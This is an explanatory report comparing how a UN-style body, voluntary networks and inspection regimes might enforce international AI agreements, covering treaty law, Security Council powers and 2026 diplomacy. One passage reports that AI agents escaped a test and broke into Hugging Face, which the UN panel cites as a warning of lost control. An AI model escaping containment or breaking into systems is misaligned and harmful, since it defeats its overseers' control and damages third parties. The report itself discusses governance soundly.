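# Can a UN-style institution hold countries to international AI agreements? The UN, looser networks and inspection regimes compared

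## What it takes to hold a country to an AI agreement

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about how they, and the companies they regulate, will build or use artificial intelligence. It might oblige them to test powerful systems before release, cap the computing that goes into any one system, or warn each other when something goes wrong. Governments have long made such commitments on nuclear weapons, tariffs, whaling and pollution, and most thinking about AI agreements draws on that experience. Proposals for AI fall roughly into three groups: a UN-style body open to every state, a looser network of cooperating governments, and a treaty with inspectors.

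As of December 2026, governments have issued many declarations on AI, but the United States and China, the leading AI powers, have no published agreement with each other that provides for inspection or penalties. Such an agreement does not look close. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in late November that President Trump had declared his country opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

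### Models, chips and computing

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers feed the model text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little after each batch to bring the output closer to what the developers want. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

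Training the largest models takes thousands of AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. The chips run for months in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power and cooling. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second for 100 days, the total is 10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators could set a figure like this as a compute threshold, above which an agreement's rules apply.

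### Why a country might sign and then cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives two reasons why even rivals might want common limits. Advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and people could lose control of it. Both dangers cross borders. A state that holds back alone may fall behind its rival, and it would gain little protection from some of these risks because the rival's system could still do the damage.

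The table shows why it is hard to hold countries to an agreement. Suppose countries A and B have agreed to limit training, and each can keep or break the agreement. In each cell, the first number is what the outcome is worth to A and the second is what it is worth to B. Only the order of the numbers and the gaps between them matter.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
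| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by breaking the limit, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice, so both break the limit and end with 1 each, although both could have had 3 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can deter cheating only if someone notices the breach. If the chance of being caught and punished is p and the penalty is C points, a country no longer gains by cheating on a partner who keeps the limit once p × C exceeds 1. Weaker monitoring therefore requires a larger penalty. With an even chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed 2 points. With a one-in-ten chance, it must exceed 10, which may be more than anyone can impose on a major power.

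The simplest penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. In the table, A gains 1 point by cheating once and loses 2 if B then abandons the limit for a round, so a government that cares about the next round should comply. This assumes that the next round will look like the last one. If one undetected breach gave A a lasting lead in AI, B's later retaliation might come too late to matter.

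The temptation to cheat also grows with the ambition of the agreement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define this "depth of cooperation" as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. A cut of 5 percent holds if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent, because the reward for cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen. These figures come from a stylised trade model and can't be applied to AI, but the pattern probably can. A cap that really slowed a leading developer would need much stronger enforcement than a promise to exchange reports would.

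The table is more hopeful if both governments believe an uncontrolled AI system would hurt their own country too. Breaking the limit while the other keeps it might then be worth only 2 instead of 4, so each would prefer to keep the limit as long as the other does. They would need reassurance that the other is keeping it, and good observation might be enough to provide that. Which version of the table fits depends on how dangerous governments think the technology is, and they disagree. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping others. On that view, the major powers would first need a shared idea of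 what stability in AI means.

### Four steps from promise to penalty

Holding a state to a rule takes four steps.

1. The state accepts an obligation.
2. Others observe its conduct. Gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping a rule is verification.
3. Someone decides that the state is in breach. This may be a court, a council, an agency's board or simply another government.
4. A cost follows. Enforcement means imposing that cost, or removing the state's means of breaking the rule.

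Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Clear evidence of a secret data centre achieves little if the council that must judge it is deadlocked, or if no government will act on the council's judgment. A state that is cheating may refuse to cooperate with inspectors, but Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation, so the state cannot end the matter by refusing. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, legal scholars quoted by Downs and colleagues, argued that a high probability of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it lowers what the cheater can expect to gain.

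### Treaties and declarations

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Signature alone can bind a state if the parties intend it to, but often a state is bound only when it ratifies the treaty, which means formally confirming its consent. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Once in force, the treaty binds its parties, and they may not use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It does not bind countries that stay out, which could matter a good deal if one of them has large data centres.

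A political declaration creates no legal duty, although newspapers call both declarations and binding texts agreements. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, the United States says its diplomats reserve words such as "shall" and "agree", and clauses on "entry into force", for binding texts. A regulation in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, gives the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European security, as an example of a document with political or moral weight but no legal force. Such commitments are attractive because they are quick to make, since an American president doesn't need approval from Congress.

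Governments can also make a promise without publishing a text, and then even what they promised is uncertain. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) recounts that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary spoke of a ban on autonomous "major military actions", while China's state news agency reported a broader wish to keep AI under human control.

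However, an agreement's legal force settles only the first step, whether a country that breaks it can be found in legal breach. A treaty may still have no inspectors or penalties, and allies or customers may put heavy pressure on a country to keep to a declaration, even though breaking it is not a legal breach.

### Compliance that changes nothing

Compliance means that a state does what it agreed to do, whether or not the agreement was the cause. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the agreement brings about. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, illustrates the difference with whaling. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total catch at roughly what the industry wanted to take anyway, so compliance looked nearly perfect but the quotas constrained almost nobody. Evidence later emerged that even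 this record was partly false, because the Soviet Union had falsified its figures and may have caught far more than its quota.

Countries can also comply by luck. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that Russia had already made huge cuts in greenhouse gases when its Kyoto Protocol commitment began, because the protocol measured cuts against emissions in 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. An AI treaty could easily have the same problem. If governments capped training runs at ten times the size of the largest one any company planned, every country would comply and no developer would change its plans. A strict cap that some states slightly exceeded might slow development more than a loose one that every state obeyed.

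Scholars disagree about what a good record of compliance proves. Chayes and Chayes held that states mostly keep their treaties, and that failures usually come from unclear wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. They recommended consultation and technical help. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is good, but argue that this is because states tend to choose treaties they can keep without much effort. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but plays no more wrong notes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. By their reasoning, an AI incident hotline may well work on goodwill, but its success would be weak evidence that a deep cap on training could do the same.

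### What the rule might require

An agreement could contain several kinds of rule, and each needs different evidence.

The lightest obligation is a duty to report incidents. The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). To prove a breach, someone has to learn of an incident that a government kept quiet. The proof will usually come from a victim, a security researcher or an employee who talks.

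Baker and colleagues imagine a rule under which developers must measure how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before offering the model widely. Anyone checking compliance would need genuine test results and proof that the tested model is the one being sold, because a developer could otherwise submit a less dangerous version for testing.

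With a cap on training, the evidence is more physical: chips, electricity and time. States report, or "declare", the sites, equipment or activities that the agreement covers. Checkers then have to establish that the declared data centres did what their owners claim and that nobody is running undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues warn that even proof that a developer stayed under a limit on computing operations does not establish that the model is safe, so somebody must still show that the technical rule serves the agreement's purpose.

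Bans on a particular use of AI are the hardest to check from a distance, because a lawfully trained model can be used for a forbidden purpose. Lethal autonomous weapons, for example, select and attack targets without a human decision, but from outside, a drone that chooses its own target may look exactly like one with a human operator. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see software and military orders, which armed forces are least willing to show. Governments have discussed these weapons in a UN forum since 2014, and in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg describes a recent setback to the effort to turn those talks into a binding treaty.

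### Three arrangements

A UN-style venue is a standing body open to all states. It works through resolutions, negotiated treaties and, on security matters, decisions of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. The United Nations itself is the existing example, and it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Its great strength is breadth. Guterres counted 111 participating countries that had never before joined discussions on the subject (UA.News, *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*). A binding AI treaty from this venue is still only an idea. In September, Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

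In a collaborative network, governments or their technical institutes cooperate through voluntary commitments, shared tests and peer pressure, without a binding treaty. The international network of government AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, is one example. Members can start work without waiting for parliaments to ratify anything, but no law prevents them from stopping.

In an inspection regime, states agree by treaty to declare their activities and let an agency enter sites to check the declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out such checks for nuclear material. This model appeals to people in the AI industry as well as scholars. Hatz cites a 2023 proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and colleagues for a similar oversight body.

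In practice, institutions mix these types. The atomic agency's inspectors gather evidence, but its board can refer a breach to the Security Council, so a UN venue may decide the penalty. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres sought talks on a framework that would combine coordinated testing, which is typical of a network, with independent oversight of the most advanced models. Voluntary schemes can also gain means of enforcement. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders have signed the Paris Call for AI Security. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that President Macron of France wants to make acceptance of the call's principles a condition of market access.

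## How a UN venue binds countries

The United Nations has four legal tools that could apply to AI. From weakest to strongest, they are General Assembly resolutions, treaties, International Court of Justice judgments and Security Council decisions. Any country can ignore an Assembly resolution or stay out of a treaty, and most can keep out of the Court. Council decisions bind every member, but any one of five countries can veto them. These rules come from the UN's founding treaty, the Charter of 1945.

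### General Assembly resolutions

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Under Article 10 of the Charter, the Assembly "may make recommendations" to them, and most of its resolutions are only recommendations. Important questions need a two-thirds majority, but the size of the majority doesn't change a resolution's legal force. A government can vote for a resolution on AI testing and then do no testing without breaking any law.

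The Assembly's firm powers are over the UN itself. It can create new bodies (Article 22), set the budget and divide the cost among members, who must pay their share (Article 17). A member that falls two full years behind loses its vote. The Assembly can therefore set up an AI panel against a member's wishes and charge that member part of the cost, but it can't make the member cooperate with the panel.

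A resolution may also help create customary law, which binds states because most of them follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. This usually takes years. Most international lawyers accept that a custom does not bind a state that persistently objected while it was forming. American officials have rejected global AI rules so often that the United States would have a good claim to this exemption.

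### Treaties

Governments can negotiate a treaty through the UN, and the General Assembly can adopt the text, but each country still decides whether to sign and ratify it. A country that joins may limit its commitment with a reservation, a statement that it rejects a provision or accepts it only in modified form. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose. The negotiators of an AI treaty could forbid reservations to its inspection clauses, but some governments might then refuse to join.

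Countries can usually withdraw from a treaty. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, the other parties would have three months to react, which is about as long as a large training run takes.

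The UN's convention against cybercrime gives an idea of how long a UN treaty can take. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a text that Russia wanted and Western governments opposed. It adopted the convention five years later and opened it for signature in October 2025. The convention takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. An AI treaty might go faster if governments were frightened enough, but the cybercrime negotiators had an older European treaty to build on, and AI negotiators would have much less to start from.

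### The International Court of Justice

Every UN member is a party to the statute of the International Court of Justice, but the Court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. A state can consent to a single case, join a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or make a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The United States ended its standing declaration in the 1980s, and China has none. A case against either over AI would therefore probably depend on a clause in the AI treaty that sends disputes to the Court, and governments often opt out of such clauses when they join a treaty.

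A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to the case. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, the loser must comply. If it does not, the winner may turn to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. After the Court ruled against the United States in 1986 in a case brought by Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

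### Security Council decisions

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Before using its strongest powers, set out in Chapter VII, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order members to cut economic ties, transport or communications with a country (Article 41), or authorise force (Article 42). If a Council decision conflicts with a country's other treaties, the decision prevails.

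A binding Security Council resolution is the only UN tool that can hold a country to a rule it never accepted. In 2004, the Council used Resolution 1540 to oblige every state, including those that had never joined the relevant weapons treaties, to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could oblige every state to criminalize the use of AI to build such weapons.

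A Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Article 27 requires a country to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but not from votes on measures under Chapter VII. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could therefore each veto Chapter VII measures against themselves. A binding Council rule on AI is conceivable if all five want it, as they did with terrorists and bioweapons, but it is hard to see one that would restrain American or Chinese developers against their governments' wishes.

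### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

So far, the UN has used only its weakest tool on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN's meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Panel is meant to assess risks, opportunities and impacts, and the Dialogue is meant for discussing policy and building consensus.

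The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must publish a report that analyses existing research. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. Military AI is outside their remit, and they have no power to enter a data centre, demand a company's test results or rule that a country has broken a promise.

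The Panel can still put awkward facts on record. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). But the Panel works from existing research, so it depends on companies and outside investigators to publish what happened. If a government and its leading company both kept an incident quiet, the Panel would have little to analyse.

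The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The Panel presented its first report there. The agenda covered AI's social and economic effects, help for countries that lack the technology, safety, and human rights. One co-chair, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, called the event a "dialogue of the dialogues" (quoted in *UN, ITU Plan Global Dialogue to Address AI-influenced Social, Economic Realities*, Okonji, 2026). That is a fair description of its powers, since delegates can compare rules and look for common ground but take on no new obligations.

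Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can next review the bodies' mandates in 2027 or 2028. They could then give the bodies "more teeth" to work on norms. He expects little material change at the UN until then, although any member can propose a new resolution at any time.

### What governments said in the autumn of 2026

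The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents led to a burst of diplomacy. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The texts and meetings that followed included many demands, so it matters which verbs those demands use.

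On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, which the Finnish president's office published. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones. The strongest sentence is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but no clause turns it into a duty. The leaders then "call for" three things:

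- Companies should develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses certain capability thresholds.

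The statement binds no one, including its signatories. It leaves companies to put even the "mandatory" testing in their own protocols, and it sets no thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But signatories have promised only to explore the idea, and no permanent member of the Security Council had signed at the launch. By November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 32 states and the Commission as signatories.

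Two days later, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. If the Council accepted that reasoning, it could treat AI as a matter of international peace and security, a precondition for acting under Chapter VII. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for systems that would let states evaluate and verify what frontier models can do. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. The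 meeting was a briefing, and the Council made no decisions.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There Guterres called on countries to develop his framework with independent oversight "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Gill had already said countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the closing statement was a political appeal by the two hosts, and it is unclear which governments will formally join it. Guterres, the framework's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December.

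The Assembly then scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build political support for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Informal meetings of the Assembly do not adopt resolutions, so the plenary could not produce even a recommendation.

Singapore's proposed UN convention would bind the countries that joined it. It would draw on the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, for technical standards, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants the UN General Assembly to open negotiations. According to Biometric Update, such a treaty would have to settle whether to give an international body enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

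Some critics think this effort is misplaced. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for coordination. But Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wants every country to license AI companies at once and bar any that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Both men have a point about speed. National law can also reach a company directly, which a UN resolution can't. But one country's law can't control what its rivals do, which is the problem an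 international agreement is supposed to solve.

### Where the United States, China and India stand

The United States hardened its public position in 2026. It had let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The United States complained that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate added that her country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence (AP, 2026).

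A week later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance should serve the needs of particular peoples "and so it must be local", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). In September, he told the Security Council that American legislators would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. In November, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen and added, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly" (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

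These statements don't rule out all cooperation. Kratsios accepts international cooperation that shares best practices, a senior American diplomat was due to attend the Bridgetown summit, and Washington has agreed to an incident channel with Beijing. The United States rejects any body that could tell it what to do, including an inspection agency. That is this administration's policy, but under the previous president, the United States sponsored the UN's first resolution on AI, in 2024.

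China presents itself as a supporter of UN rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as "not opposed to international oversight" within a UN framework. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that he also accused "some major powers" of using monopoly and "digital hegemony" to keep their technological superiority. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China asked it to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". These interests are sincere, since China faces American limits on chip exports. They are also easy to state, because nobody has yet asked China to accept a text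 that would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian statement, which mentions verification.

India's main concern is access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the world needed collective efforts on governance and standards, and that governance also meant promoting innovation and ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. India belongs to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that asks at the UN for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give them a fair part. India could therefore support a UN treaty if it provided chips, training and money as well as imposing restrictions.

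A vote in late November shows how these positions combine. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, proposed a resolution that supported the Panel and the Dialogue and affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

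The opponents included strong supporters of international AI rules. Norway, which had just asked the UN to explore a new AI institution, voted against. So did Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand and described their objections as mainly procedural. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before its talks had begun. EconoTimes gives 47 abstentions, so the exact count is uncertain, but the split is clear. Governments that can't agree on a non-binding text will probably find it much harder to agree on a cap on training.

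### A test case: the UN's norms for cyberspace

The UN has already tried to restrain what states do with software. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms of responsible conduct in cyberspace. One is that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Another is that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding. On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them.

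On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world and caused damage that the White House later estimated at around $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in 2018. In 2020 the EU imposed sanctions on a Russian military intelligence unit over both attacks, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers. Russia denied responsibility.

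The UN carried out only the first of the four steps from promise to penalty. Private security firms and national intelligence services gathered the evidence, individual governments decided who was to blame, and the EU and the United States imposed the penalties. No UN body was responsible for determining that Russia had broken a norm, and Russia could have blocked such a finding in any forum that works by consensus. An AI norm adopted in the same way would have the same gaps.

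Talks among the experts broke down in 2017 over how international law applies to cyberspace, but in 2021 a working group open to all UN members reaffirmed the 2015 norms by consensus. Diplomats built a directory of national contacts, which more than 100 governments have joined, so that officials can reach each other quickly in a crisis. In July 2025 the members agreed to replace their temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, due to start work in 2026. It will hold regular meetings on threats, norms and help for poorer states, and will decide by consensus. It has no power to investigate an attack or name an attacker.

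It is hard to tell how much the norms changed behaviour, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. The norms probably made it easier for allies to condemn NotPetya in the same terms, since everyone had already agreed not to attack critical infrastructure. They clearly did not deter a state that wanted to attack and expected to get away with it.

### The case for the UN, and its limits

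The best argument for the UN is that many countries have no other forum. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries took part in none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. These countries use AI and are harmed by its failures but have no frontier developer of their own. Gill, citing the World Development Report, says that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and the poorest have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. At the UN she can at least raise that with the company's home government.

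Broad membership also gives rules a legitimacy that a club of rich countries lacks, and it could make evidence more credible. Chinese and American officials may each dismiss the other country's reports on their models, but the Panel includes two Chinese and two American experts. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN should concentrate on problems that national law can't contain, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. That seems a sensible focus for the UN, which has 193 members but no inspectors.

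The same breadth makes decisions slow and vague. Some members want faster AI development and others want a pause, so a text they can all accept usually commits them to little. The Assembly can decide by majority vote instead, as it did with the Russian draft, but the outvoted countries may be the ones with the data centres. Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few developers, and the countries where they are based, can slow the technology down.

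The UN is also short of money. Its 2026 budget is $3.45 billion, after cuts of about 15 percent in funding and nearly 19 percent in staff. Members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July. He has proposed a fund to help poorer countries with AI and hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Bridgetown statement named no donors. The shortage already affects who can take part. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured money for the poorest countries to participate properly in the next Dialogue.

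Defenders of the UN reply that binding law often begins with non-binding texts and shared science. The Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on outer space in 1963, and four years later governments turned its principles into the Outer Space Treaty. The UN's climate panel, on which supporters modelled the AI panel, began work in 1988, and countries signed a climate convention in 1992. The cybercrime convention is a closer parallel to AI. It began with a divided vote on a Russian resolution, which received 79 votes in favour, the same number as Russia's AI draft. Five years later, the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote.

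This reply is right about how law develops, but it depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI: the leading powers must want the treaty, and there must be enough time. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one in 1967 because each feared nuclear weapons in orbit, whereas Oweke calls winning over today's American government "an extremely uphill task". As for time, the climate convention itself set no binding cuts, and those in the later Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, without the United States. A similar delay would seriously weaken an AI treaty if the dangers arrive as soon as some developers expect.

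### A binding treaty with little follow-up

A treaty on AI already exists outside the UN. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. It opened the convention for signature that September, and countries outside Europe may join. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

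Under the convention, parties "shall" ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they must provide remedies for people whose rights AI has harmed. But the exceptions are large. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, a government may apply the convention's obligations directly or choose "other appropriate measures", which gives it considerable freedom in how it regulates the firms that build frontier models.

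Follow-up on the convention consists mainly of reports and meetings. Each party must report to a conference of the parties on what it has done, within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have effective domestic oversight by bodies that can act independently. Parties settle disagreements about the convention through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no inspectors, no court of its own and no penalties, and a party may leave on a few months' notice.

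So the convention does more than the UN's AI texts at the first of the four steps, because a party that ignored it would be breaking international law, but it does little more at the other three. Suppose a party exempted a company's risky model on national security grounds, and the model then caused harm abroad. Other governments could ask questions at the next conference and protest, but they would have no right to examine the model or see the evidence behind the exemption.

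## How a looser network influences countries

Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, which creates legal duties but does little to follow them up, a collaborative network has no legal duties to enforce. Its influence has to come from its members continuing to meet, comparing results, publishing what they find and deciding whom to trust. That can be enough to change what governments do. The best example comes from banking, where a body with no founding treaty has pushed dozens of countries to rewrite their criminal laws. The existing AI networks do very little of what made that body effective.

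### Pressure without a treaty

Repeated dealing gives governments a stronger reason to keep their word when partners notice cheating sooner. In the training-limit example, a country gains 1 point a year while its cheating goes unnoticed and loses 2 points a year afterwards. Suppose the partner takes k years to notice and then never cooperates again, and let w be the weight a government gives to each year compared with the year before. The country does better by keeping the limit as long as w^k is at least 1/3. If the partner notices within a year, a w of about 0.33 is enough, so even a short-sighted government should comply. If noticing takes four years, w has to be at least 0.76, and ministers who expect to lose office in two years may not look that far ahead. The threat is also less targeted in a large group, because members who stop sharing information to punish one cheat hurt everyone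 else too.

Shared technical methods influence countries less visibly. If several governments test AI models in the same way, they can compare results, and a minister who calls a national model safe has to explain a poor score on the common test. Smaller countries can copy the method instead of developing their own. But a government has a reason to prefer a different test if its leading company does badly on the common one.

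Some networks use peer review, in which officials from other countries examine a member's laws and practice and publish what they find. Opposition politicians and journalists at home can then use the findings against the government. Peer review loses its force when reviewers go easy on each other because their own countries will be reviewed too, or when the government under review can soften the report before it is published.

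If a government breaks a promise, others may also be slower to believe its next one. Scholars dispute how much this matters. The political scientists George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, so one that breaks its environmental promises can remain a trusted military ally. If they are right, the United States or China could drop an AI pledge with little harm to its other dealings. If the pledge was vague, nobody can show that the government broke it.

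A looser network puts the most pressure on countries through benefits that only members get, such as early warnings, test data or access to a market. A country misses out on these if it stays out or loses its membership. The pressure fails if outsiders can get the benefits anyway, or if the members need the outsider more than it needs them.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The most visible AI network is a series of summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced the first government institutes for testing advanced models.

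Companies made the most specific promises, at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen firms agreed to protect unreleased model weights, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and publish safety frameworks before the next summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A safety framework is a company's own plan for measuring dangerous capabilities and responding to any it finds. More organisations joined later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. Because the frameworks had to be published by a deadline, outsiders could check at least part of the commitments.

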